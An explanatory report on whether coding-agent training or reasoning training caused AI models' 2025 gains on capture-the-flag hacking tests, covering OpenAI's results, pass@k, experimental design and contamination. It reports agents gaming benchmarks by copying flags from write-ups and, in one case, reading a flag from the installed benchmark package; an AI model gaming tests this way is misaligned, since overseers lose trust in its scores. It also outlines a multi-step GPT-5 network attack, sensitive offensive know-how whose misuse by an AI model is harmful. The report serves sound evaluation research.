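# Did coding-agent training or general reasoning training drive AI gains in capture-the-flag hacking tests?

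## What are the two explanations for the 2025 gains?

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a computer-security puzzle. The organiser prepares a target, such as a website with a security flaw or a message encrypted with a weak cipher, and puts a short secret string, called the flag, where only someone who breaks the target can read it. Submitting the correct string solves the challenge. Hackers have competed in CTFs since the 1990s, and AI developers now use them to measure how well a language model can hack. The target is a dummy, so attacking it harms nobody, and marking only requires comparing the submitted string with the flag.

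CTF scores rose steeply in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5 was the company's general-purpose model, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max belonged to Codex, its line of software-engineering agents. The more obvious explanation is that training on programming work may have made the model better at exploiting flaws in software. But since 2024 developers have also trained models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. CTF challenges are hard problems of this kind, so the reasoning training may have raised the scores instead.

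Whether coding-agent training or general reasoning training explains the gains matters to anyone who hopes to predict or limit hacking skill. If either explanation is right, the skill is a by-product of improving coding or reasoning, which developers want to do anyway, and keeping hacking material out of the training data would not prevent it. If the gains came instead from training on security tasks, a developer could limit them by doing less of that training.

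### What the puzzles demand

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, sorts capture-the-flag challenges into five categories. In web challenges, the solver gets the flag by exploiting vulnerable software on a virtual machine over the network. In reverse engineering, the solver works out what a program does and finds its weakness. In binary exploitation, which competitors call "pwn", the solver looks for inputs that make a running program misbehave and reveal a secret. In cryptography challenges, the solver is given either an encrypted flag or a remote system that protects the flag with cryptography. The miscellaneous category covers the rest. Many competitions also include forensics, where the flag is hidden in a disk image, a recording of network traffic or an altered picture, but OpenAI's list does not.

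A beginner's cryptography challenge might consist of the line `iodj{zhdn_nhbv}` and a hint that flags look like `flag{...}`. The braces are in the expected places, so the cipher leaves punctuation unchanged and probably replaces each letter with another. Comparing `iodj` with `flag` shows that each of the first four letters has moved three places forward in the alphabet. Moving every letter back three places gives `flag{weak_keys}`.

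In harder challenges, the solver still guesses at a mechanism from a clue and tests the guess against the target, but has to do this several times. OpenAI requires solutions at its collegiate and professional levels to chain two or more exploitation steps, and it excludes challenges that a solver could crack by copying a textbook example. An in-house expert assigns the levels. OpenAI used to report results for every level, including high school, but by November 2025 models had improved so much that it reported only the professional level.

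### How an AI agent attempts a challenge

A language model only produces text. To let it act on a target, developers put it inside a harness, software that runs the commands the model writes and returns their output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. After each tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message.

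A model might solve the cipher above with three commands. It could list the files, print the one that holds the message, and run a short script that tries all 25 possible shifts, then pick out the one line that reads as English. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one request. Every command and output stays in the prompt, but the model has a fixed context window, the largest number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one query, including its own answer. Codex stays within this limit through compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute once the token count passes a threshold, and the model continues from there.

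For its CTF tests, OpenAI gives the model a Linux machine with common offensive security tools preinstalled. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 10 context windows. OpenAI runs 16 rollouts (complete attempts) per challenge and reports pass@12.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

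pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a challenge on one try in ten has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 tries, which is its pass@12. So the 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max does not mean that the model solves three out of four challenges on a given try. OpenAI says it records the metric "over the best set of rollouts", which leaves the exact calculation unclear.

Extra attempts also raise scores substantially on real tasks. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open model to repair software and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public code. The trained model fixed 39.0% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 58.4% with ten. Before training, it fixed 11.4% with one attempt and 31.0% with ten. The untrained model with ten attempts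 scored only eight points below the trained model with one, so someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake extra attempts for extra skill.

### General reasoning training

OpenAI drew public attention to this method in September 2024 with its o1 model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI did not publish most of the details, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published far more about its own reasoning model, so its account shows the steps more clearly.

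In reasoning training, a model works on problems whose answers a program can check. It attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning before each answer, and the program grades the results. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that simple rules determined the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek-R1. The rules checked whether the answer matched, the code ran correctly and the output followed the required format. DeepSeek gave this version no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate.

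The update then compares the attempts with one another. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an "advantage", which Golubev and colleagues set out as

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two of them earn a reward of 1. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of about +2 and each failure about −0.5. The update raises the probability of every token in the two successes and lowers it for every token in the eight failures. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

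Under this scheme, a model learns to double-check its arithmetic because attempts that include double-checking reach the right answer more often, even though the checking itself isn't rewarded. OpenAI says o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem. Its accuracy also kept rising as OpenAI let it think for longer, so a model with this training benefits more from a large token allowance.

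DeepSeek found that pure reinforcement learning left R1-Zero's output hard to read and prone to mixing languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer process for the finished model. DeepSeek started with a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, ran reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other material. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning to make the model helpful and harmless. Training on checkable problems was therefore one stage in the middle of this process, and commercial reasoning models probably went through a similar mix of training.

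### Agentic coding training

The clearest example of coding-agent training in OpenAI's own documentation is GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 further optimised for software engineering. Its training tasks included building whole projects from scratch, adding features and tests, debugging, restructuring large bodies of code, and reviewing code changes for critical flaws. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) says the company trained the model using reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments. This training taught it to write code in the style people prefer, follow instructions exactly, and keep running tests until they pass.

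Neither document explains how OpenAI turned this into a reward. Open projects do explain theirs, and they use very similar methods. A task begins with a bug report and a snapshot of the affected code inside a sandbox, an isolated machine where the model can do no damage. In Golubev and colleagues' set-up, the model can run any shell command, edit files, search the code and submit its work. It reads a file, makes a change, runs something, gets an error and has to decide how to respond. The open model in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) can take up to 200 such turns. When the agent stops, the training system in *Sandman* (2026) extracts its changes and applies them to a clean copy of the code in a separate sandbox, where the tests run. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a reward of 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise, with no partial credit and no second model to judge quality. The group comparison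 then works much as it does for mathematics.

The two kinds of training differ in what happens between receiving a task and being graded. Golubev and colleagues describe mathematics training as a degenerate case of interaction, because the environment gives no feedback until the model has finished. In software work, the model never sees the full state of the machine. It sees what its commands print, infers the rest, and acts again. Success depends on reading error messages correctly and noticing a wrong assumption before running many more commands that rely on it.

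Some of what a model gains this way is basic skill at using its tools. The untrained model in Golubev and colleagues' experiment failed mostly because it wrote badly formatted commands. They first fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts, leaving out the turns with formatting errors, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39%. About a third of the gain therefore came from the first step, which was meant largely to get the model to use its tools properly. A frontier model such as GPT-5 could presumably do that already, so the size of this gain is a poor guide to how much OpenAI's models gained.

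None of these training recipes rewards persistence itself, and Golubev and colleagues deduct reward from rollouts that exceed a set number of steps. A long attempt earns reward when it ends in passing tests. GPT-5-Codex seems to have learned in training to work longer when the task calls for it. On requests from OpenAI's own employees, it used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5 for the lightest tenth, but spent twice as long reasoning, editing, testing and trying again for the heaviest tenth. OpenAI also saw it work alone for more than seven hours on large tasks, fixing test failures as it went.

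### The plain case for each

Start with reasoning. Plenty of CTFs turn on an insight that no amount of typing will supply. If a server leaks part of an encryption key, the solver needs to see which equation the leak makes solvable; after that the script is short. Reverse engineering asks for similar work, as the solver reads low-level code and holds a theory of the program in mind while testing it line by line. The habits that OpenAI reported for o1, above all dropping an approach that is not working, are the habits of a good CTF player. And because professional challenges chain several steps, a moderate improvement in reasoning could produce a dramatic one in the score. A model that gets each of three necessary inferences right 70% of the time completes the chain 34% of the time. Raise the 70% to 90% and it completes the chain 73% of the time. (These are made-up numbers, but they show that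 a score can double without anything like a doubling of ability.)

The case for coding training is that attempting a CTF challenge is much like debugging. Both involve a terminal, unfamiliar code, scripts that almost work and error messages. The chance of error also compounds over a series of commands, as it does over a chain of inferences. OpenAI leaned toward this explanation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results. It named better handling of long tasks as one of the primary causes, since most cyber challenges require exploring many paths with commands whose verbose output fills the context window. It wrote that vulnerability discovery involves running many commands and trying different tools with "an almost brute-force approach". Code review is a more direct link, because reviewers checking for critical flaws are often looking for the same mistakes that attackers exploit.

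OpenAI knows the training best, but its explanation supports the coding account less than it first appears to. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) credits the improved cybersecurity results to coherent work across several context windows. That ability could come from coding practice or from compaction, which lets any long attempt continue, and the document does not separate the two. The GPT-5-Codex documents are also mixed evidence. OpenAI reported a significant improvement on CTFs for that model, without giving a figure, but wrote that its additional training data emphasised human-like coding style to make the model more usable. Tidier code does not help capture flags, so if that emphasis describes most of the extra data, the improvement must have come from some other part of the training, perhaps the long loops of running and fixing code.

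### Where the two overlap, and what else could explain the rise

The two explanations are hard to separate because developers combine the two kinds of training. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes the first Codex model, codex-1, as a version of the reasoning model o3 optimised for software engineering. OpenAI (2025) said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o3 and the smaller o4-mini to use tools and to reason about when to use them, so o3's own training already went beyond pure reasoning. By November, OpenAI had built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a foundational reasoning model that it had already trained on agentic tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use.

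A "general" OpenAI model of late 2025 had thus already done agentic coding work in training, and its Codex sibling had done more. Comparing the two can show what the extra coding practice added, but not how the general model would have performed without any. Reasoning training also included some coding. DeepSeek's reasoning rewards involved running the model's code to check it, though writing a single program in one go is very different from working through a 200-turn session. The open recipes separate the two kinds of training more clearly, and *Rufus-Air* trains its coding agent in a separate stage.

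Several other causes could produce the same rise. One is security training, meaning direct practice at finding vulnerabilities or solving CTFs. OpenAI does not list it among the training tasks of GPT-5-Codex or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but wrote in December 2025 that it was investing in strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity work. A larger working budget, in tokens, context windows or attempts, raises scores even if the model stays the same. Irregular, an outside firm, tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction, which lets the model work across context windows. OpenAI reported that the firm found the model's offensive skills similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker. The harness can also improve, with better tools or a clearer way of returning output. Finally, the newer model may be built on a better base model that absorbed more knowledge before either kind of reinforcement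 learning began. That knowledge could include published solutions to the test's challenges, which OpenAI draws from public sources. Between August and November, OpenAI changed the underlying reasoning model, the coding training and the model's ability to work across context windows, so the 49-point difference alone is not enough to attribute the gain to any one of them.

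## What would show that one kind of training caused a gain?

To separate the effects of the two kinds of training, a developer could make four versions of one base model. One would get neither kind, one only reasoning training, one only agentic coding training, and one both. All four would attempt the same unseen challenges in the same harness, with the same limits on tokens, turns and attempts. Apart from luck, any difference in their scores would come from the training. No frontier developer appears to have published this experiment for CTFs.

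The versions need a common base because reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do. In experiments on synthetic problems, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that later training improved reasoning only when pre-training had already supplied the basic steps. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that two base models with similar scores may respond quite differently to the same later training. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found different responses when they trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programming problems. Accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 69.0% to 72.0% for the version already tuned to follow instructions, and fell from 56.4% to 50.8% for the raw base model. They attributed the raw model's losses partly to formatting, because after training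 on rigidly structured code it wrote answers that the grading program could not read.

### Why the credit depends on the order

Suppose the four versions solved these shares of the challenges. The numbers are invented.

| | Without coding training | With coding training |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 10% | 15% |
| With reasoning training | 25% | 50% |

Together, the two kinds of training raise the score by 40 points, from 10% to 50%. If the developer adds reasoning training first, the score rises to 25%, so reasoning gets credit for 15 points and coding for the other 25. If coding training comes first, coding gets credit for only 5 points and reasoning for 35. Coding's share of the gain drops from 62.5% to 12.5%, even though the finished model is the same.

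The order matters because the two trainings reinforce each other. Separately they add 15 and 5 points, which makes 20, but together they add 40. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = both − reasoning only − coding only + neither = 50 − 25 − 15 + 10 = 20 points

These 20 points appear only when a model has both kinds of training, so it makes no sense to ask which kind "mainly" produced them. With only one, a model might spot the weakness in a cipher but fail to get its script working, or write excellent scripts for the wrong idea.

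One option is to average the results from the two orders, which credits reasoning with 25 points and coding with 15. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used it to divide improvements in image recognition among better algorithms, more computing power and more data. The share for algorithms ranged from 24.9% to 70.6%, depending on which two models the paper compared. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the same method and attributed between 60% and 95% of the gains to computing power. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but it splits the interaction equally by rule, so the equal split isn't evidence that the causes were equally important. The average can also mislead a developer deciding whether to drop coding training, because removing it from the finished model would lower the score by 25 points, not 15.

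Many published ablations measure only one order, crediting each ingredient with the gain it would add if it came last. *SCOPE* (2026) removed one of four kinds of practice task at a time from a model's training. Removing long-form question answering lowered scores by 3.0 points on average, while removing any one of the others lowered them by 1.5 to 1.9. In the invented example, this method would credit reasoning with 35 points and coding with 25, for a total of 60 points when the actual gain was 40. Separately measured effects can also overstate the combined effect in real experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing power various design improvements save when training language models. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together produced a 7.9-fold gain.

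Two kinds of training can also interfere with each other. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, came close to the four-version design using small open models that answer questions with a search engine. They kept an untrained model and trained three others on the same data. One learned only from the tokens in which it reasoned, one only from the tokens in which it called the tool, and one from both. They needed two further combinations to solve for all the effects. Each kind of learning mostly helped by itself, but the two together usually helped less than the sum of their separate effects. When they gave each kind its own set of trainable parameters, average accuracy for one model rose from 33.6% to 39.9%, which supports their view that the two had been interfering. However, splitting a single course of training in two is different from combining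 mathematics practice with software practice. By contrast, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers ran more stably and reached a higher level when the base model had already seen examples of tool use.

Even a perfect four-version experiment would not show what the model learned from the coding training. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model whose score on a software benchmark rose after training on 363 long tasks, none of them in software engineering. Coding practice could likewise help with CTFs by teaching a model to check its work and keep track of its goal, rather than by teaching it anything specific to code.

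### A larger budget as a third cause

The developer should also test each of the four versions with a small and a large working budget, making budget a third factor in the experiment. Training can improve how well a model uses a large budget, and a test with a small budget would miss that gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves 20% of challenges in one context window and 22% in ten, because it loses track of its work when the first window fills up. After training on long tasks, it still solves 20% in one window but solves 40% in ten. A one-window test would show no gain from the training, and a ten-window test would show an 18-point gain. Comparing the old model in one window with the new model in ten would show a 20-point gain, 18 points of which require both the training and the larger budget.

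OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications with known flaws. According to the system card, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can extend its work across multiple context windows, so the gap could reflect differences in training, in how much work each model could do on a task, or both.

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, ran a full three-factor experiment, though with tools instead of training. An agent translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The researchers kept the model and core instructions fixed and tested all eight combinations of three tools. A search tool added 12.4 points when the agent could not compile its work, but only 1.2 points when it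 could. Testing search only alongside the compiler would have made it look nearly useless. The agent handled nearly half the statements within eight steps, and its gains levelled off at around 14 of the 24 steps allowed. A comparison at one step budget could fall before or after gains level off, so testing at several budgets is safer.

### How pass@12 distorts a comparison

Pass@12 can make a small change in reliability look large. If every challenge had a 5% success rate per attempt, pass@12 would be 46%. Raising the success rate by five points, to 10%, would raise pass@12 by 26 points, to 72%. Going from 20% to 40% also doubles the success rate, but pass@12 would rise by only about seven points, from 93% to almost 100%.

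If OpenAI's 27% and 76% are both pass@12 scores, they would correspond to roughly 3% and 11% per attempt, assuming every attempt at every challenge has the same chance of success. That would still be about a fourfold improvement, but a gain of about 8 points rather than 49. Real challenges vary in difficulty, though, which makes the conversion unreliable. For example, a model that always solves one challenge in twenty and never solves the rest scores 5% both per attempt and on pass@12. Only results for each challenge can show which situation applies.

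The choice of metric can even reverse the sign of an interaction. If all challenges are equally hard, the four invented versions would have pass@12 scores of 72% with neither training, 97% with reasoning, 86% with coding and nearly 100% with both. Reasoning alone adds 25 points and coding alone adds 14, but together they add only 28. The two kinds of training strongly reinforced each other on a single attempt, but they seem to overlap on pass@12 because scores cannot exceed 100%. An experiment on causes should therefore report success per attempt alongside pass@12.

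### Contamination and small test sets

The ideal experiment would use unseen challenges because CTF players publish write-ups of their solutions. A model may have read these in training (contamination), or an agent with web access may look them up during the test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older models on live competitions, before anyone had published solutions. The models solved 6.3% of those challenges, compared with 14.4% on a public benchmark built from competitions between 2017 and 2023. When the researchers added web search to an agent, its benchmark score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to copy flags or use write-ups. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it.

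The gap between old and live challenges doesn't measure memorisation exactly, since the live contests may have been harder. Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenge, and the average score fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. But the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", which could also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge.

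*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the command logs of 1,435 attempts by six recent models. Depending on the benchmark, the logs showed a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the flags the models recovered. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking of the models. Outright recall seemed rare. Human reviewers judged that nine of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning were memorised. The audit would probably miss a model that remembered the method from a write-up and carried it out, because the log would still show a real exploit.

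Contamination matters most when the models being compared were built on different base models, because a newer one's training data may include more write-ups. Small test sets are a problem for every comparison. Cybench, a widely used public benchmark, has 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points. A model that solves half of them has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar ones. OpenAI calculates its intervals for single-attempt scores by resampling a model's attempts at the same problems, so they don't reflect how the score might change with different problems. It warns that this method can understate the uncertainty for very small sets.

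Interactions are even harder to measure, because the calculation combines the errors of four scores. If each invented version made one attempt at its own 40 challenges, the estimated interaction would be 20 points, give or take 25. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 250 challenges per version, or fewer if all the versions faced the same ones.

### Ranking the available evidence

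Ablations provide the strongest evidence, because the experimenter changes the training directly. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared two tool-use training runs with the same model, data, reward and settings, but required the model to reason before acting in only one. That run reached a reward of 0.45, against 0.28 for the other. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with coding tools beat reasoning-only training on mathematics, but that comparison changed the model's access to tools as well as its training. The main weakness of ablations is that researchers usually run them on small open models, and effects can grow with size. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found that one change of architecture saved far more computing power in larger training runs. An ablation can therefore show that coding practice can raise CTF scores, but not how much it raised the scores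 of OpenAI's models.

Sibling models come next. They are much closer to the frontier and probably share a base model, so contamination from pre-training largely cancels out. But comparing a general reasoning model with its coding sibling covers only the bottom row of the invented table. Coding training adds 25 points in that row, and the comparison could not show that it adds only 5 without reasoning training. The coding sibling may also have had a larger budget or some security training.

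Comparisons of successive model generations are weaker evidence because so much can change between releases. They show that scores rose and when, but they can help identify the cause only if the developer discloses what it changed and tests both models under the same conditions. To study whether training gains carry over to other subjects, *Breaking Barriers* (2025) both compared existing pairs of models and ran its own training experiments.

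Patterns across challenge categories can make an explanation more or less plausible. A gain only in cryptography would suggest better reasoning, while a gain only in web challenges would suggest more practice with software. But most challenges need both reasoning and software skills. Milner and colleagues found that outside web challenges, the exploitation stage mostly consisted of writing and running a script. Dividing an already small test set by category also leaves few challenges in each group.

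Developers' statements rank last as evidence of cause, though developers know things that outsiders cannot check. A developer's statement that a model practised on real software tasks is good evidence that it did, but the developer's explanation of why the model's score then rose is only a hypothesis unless a published comparison supports it. Developers also rarely describe their training data in full, so a model may have had security training that its developer did not mention.

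## How far did general reasoning models get on CTFs?

Between December 2024 and August 2025, OpenAI published CTF results for several models that it marketed as general reasoners. These results show how much its models had improved at CTFs before it released GPT-5-Codex, though comparing successive models gives only weak evidence of what caused the improvement. In its comments on the results, OpenAI also explains much about what limited the early models.

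### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the model worked on over a hundred challenges in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. It had 12 attempts at each challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives the same limits for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released in January 2025. For o3 and o4-mini, released that April, OpenAI used the pass@12 method described earlier and counted only runs without web access.

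With 12 attempts, the models solved these shares of the challenges:

| Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

OpenAI has since replaced this version of the test, so its scores are useful only for comparison with one another. OpenAI's written results give no score for GPT-4o, the chat model that preceded o1, so they don't show how much the first round of reasoning training added. The nearest substitute is a simulated network attack that OpenAI ran alongside the o3 CTFs. A model starts on one Linux machine and has to get onto a second, then gain administrator rights there. No model managed this alone or with hints. When OpenAI supplied part of the solution code, o3 and o4-mini solved it reliably, and o1 and o3-mini could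 solve it too. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o but does not name it among the successes. This suggests that the reasoning models had an edge, although they only had to complete a partly written attack.

In the CTFs, OpenAI found that o1 often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly. At other times it missed the key insight or stuck with a strategy that had failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, saw a similar gap between reasoning and execution when it gave an early version of o1 a range of multi-step tasks. The model solved a reasoning task that METR had never seen a public model solve. Yet METR judged that about 70% of the model's failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly. With a simple harness, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. After METR adapted the harness, partly by having the system choose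 among six options at each step, o1 outperformed the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still used the simple harness.

Even the ranking of the two o1 models seems to have depended on something other than reasoning. The finished o1 scored below o1-preview at every level, which OpenAI attributed largely to the preview's better instruction-following. o3-mini then beat o1 at every level, but its eight-point lead on professional challenges is small. If the three levels are about equal in size, eight points is only about three challenges, and OpenAI had updated a few challenges (under 10% of the set) between the two evaluations.

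The jump to o3 is much too large to explain that way. o3 scored 59% on the professional challenges, while the best earlier model in the table, o3-mini, scored 21%. If every challenge were equally hard, o1's 13% would correspond to a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt and o3's 59% to about 7.2%, a sixfold improvement. OpenAI attributed the gain over earlier o-series models to "improved tool use and ability to make use of long rollouts" and did not mention better reasoning.

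### When tool use entered the training

OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* describes two changes that could have raised the CTF scores. The company added the tool-use training mentioned earlier, and it increased training compute and the amount of reasoning at answer time by another factor of ten. The o3 runs may also have allowed longer attempts, since the o1 and o3-mini runs were limited to 60 rounds of tool use and OpenAI's description of the o3 runs mentions no limit. The published results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the 46-point gap between o1 and o3 on professional challenges.

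The o1 scores may not measure reasoning alone either. METR complained that it had no information about "the tool-use formats the model was trained with", which implies that o1 had seen some tool use in training. OpenAI did not describe that training, and examples of how to format a command are very different from reinforcement learning on whole tasks. But OpenAI did use reinforcement learning on tool use before o3 came out. In February 2025, it announced that it had used this method to train deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on tasks that required a browser and Python.

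Training a model to use tools is also broader than agentic coding training. It could involve searching the web or running short calculations, without long sessions of repairing software and rerunning tests. The o3 result therefore favours tool practice over reasoning alone as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the practice had to involve software engineering. The result also fits the earlier suggestion that each kind of training makes the other more useful. If o1 could already generate good ideas but couldn't carry them out, a fairly small amount of tool practice could have produced a large gain, most of which depended on existing reasoning ability.

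The evidence of coding practice is more direct for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes reasoning training much like o1's. It also describes agentic coding tasks that the model could not complete because of an obstacle such as missing network access, and tasks in which OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. The model earned reward for admitting that it could not finish. This training was meant to teach honesty rather than coding skill, but it shows that GPT-5 worked as a coding agent during training, and OpenAI probably also gave it coding tasks that it could finish.

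### The harder test set of July 2025

OpenAI rebuilt its CTF set before it tested GPT-5. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's July 2025 system card for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, describes the change. OpenAI added more recent challenges, balanced the challenge types across difficulty levels, and removed tasks that were trivial or did not test meaningful hacking skill. Models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set, and OpenAI warned against comparing the results directly with those in earlier system cards.

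It did not specify whether the drop was relative or in percentage points. If it was relative, o3's 59% on professional challenges would become roughly 30% to 41%. If it was in percentage points, the score would become 9% to 29%. Either way, GPT-5's 27% in August, the baseline for the later rise, does not mean that the model had lost half of o3's skill. Plotting 59%, 27% and 76% on one chart would wrongly suggest that performance collapsed and then recovered.

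OpenAI reran o3 and o4-mini to connect the old and new sets. ChatGPT agent did about as well as those two models, slightly better on collegiate challenges and slightly worse on the other two levels. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model and its smaller "mini" version did not appear to improve on earlier releases, and that o3 still had the highest score on professional challenges.

Neither explanation easily accounts for this flat result. GPT-5's two reasoning models had OpenAI's highest scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, so their coding had improved. GPT-5 was also the newer reasoning model, yet its score on OpenAI's own CTFs did not rise.

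Outside testers did find an improvement. For the same system card, the security firm Pattern Labs let GPT-5 take 50 turns on each of its hacking challenges and ran each challenge several times. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. o3 had failed several of the challenges that GPT-5 solved. XBOW (2025), a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for flaws in a customer's systems), reported that GPT-5 more than doubled its agent's performance. XBOW has a commercial interest in that result, and its measure includes the agent it built around the model. But together the two reports suggest that GPT-5 had gained some hacking ability that OpenAI's CTF set-up did not bring out.

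One of the Pattern Labs challenges illustrates that ability. The flag was on a client machine that regularly read its connection settings from a shared file server, then contacted a web server through a proxy, an intermediary that relays its traffic. GPT-5 first attacked the client directly and failed. It then scanned the network and examined the file server, where it found the client's logs and the private key that the network used to vouch for genuine servers. From these it worked out that the client proved its identity by sending whatever file the server requested. GPT-5 forged a certificate, set up a fake proxy and server, edited the shared settings to point to them, and requested the flag from the client. The attack required seeing how the parts of the system fitted together, but also getting two pieces of server software to work, so it could count as a success for either kind of training.

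The length of an attempt may also matter. On OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5's mini version did noticeably better than the full reasoning model. With hints, the mini version became the first model to break into the simulated online retailer, the harder of the two original scenarios. OpenAI thought the full model probably did worse because it typically ran for less time. That explanation is plausible, since a smaller model would not normally reason better, though the two models scored about the same on the CTFs.

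### GPT-5 in live competitions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, entered GPT-5 in three live competitions against human teams (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). Its researchers either pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's Codex software. In a short ChatGPT prompt, they told the model it was a professional CTF player, gave it the task description and files, and asked for a full solution. ChatGPT sometimes produced a solution that did not work, then corrected it in one try after seeing the error message. So a person relayed material to and from ChatGPT for at least some of the solves, but the paper does not describe anyone supplying ideas.

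| Competition | GPT-5's place | Weight in CTFtime's rankings |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF Quals | 25th of 368 teams | 96.29 |
| corCTF | 49th of 474 teams | 82.00 |
| snakeCTF Quals | 43rd of 518 teams | 36.65 |

Reworr and colleagues treated snakeCTF as a test run. CTFtime is a website that ranks teams and gives more weight to stronger events. The ASIS qualifier was among the year's top eight events in the usual format, in which teams choose from a board of separate challenges. At ASIS, GPT-5 finished one place behind The Flat Network Society, which was ranked third in the world at the time, and one place ahead of thehackerscrew, which was ranked seventh.

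The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so GPT-5 could not have read the solutions in training. Contamination is therefore much less of a concern in this study than in OpenAI's set of public challenges. CTFtime's *ASIS CTF Quals 2025* lists the event for 6 and 7 September, and CTFtime has corCTF ending on 1 September. GPT-5-Codex came out later that month, so GPT-5 reached 25th place without any gains from the Codex training.

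GPT-5 solved ten challenges across the three events. Palisade Research's *Solutions Overview* gives the category of each one and the setting that solved it:

| Category | Solved with GPT-5 Pro | Solved with GPT-5 High |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Empties, Triple Flavor, Abramov | |
| Reverse engineering | | Storm, Pain Is Justice, Xelophene |
| Web | Under the Beamers, Msbug's Revenge | ScrapScrap I |
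| Miscellaneous | Control | |

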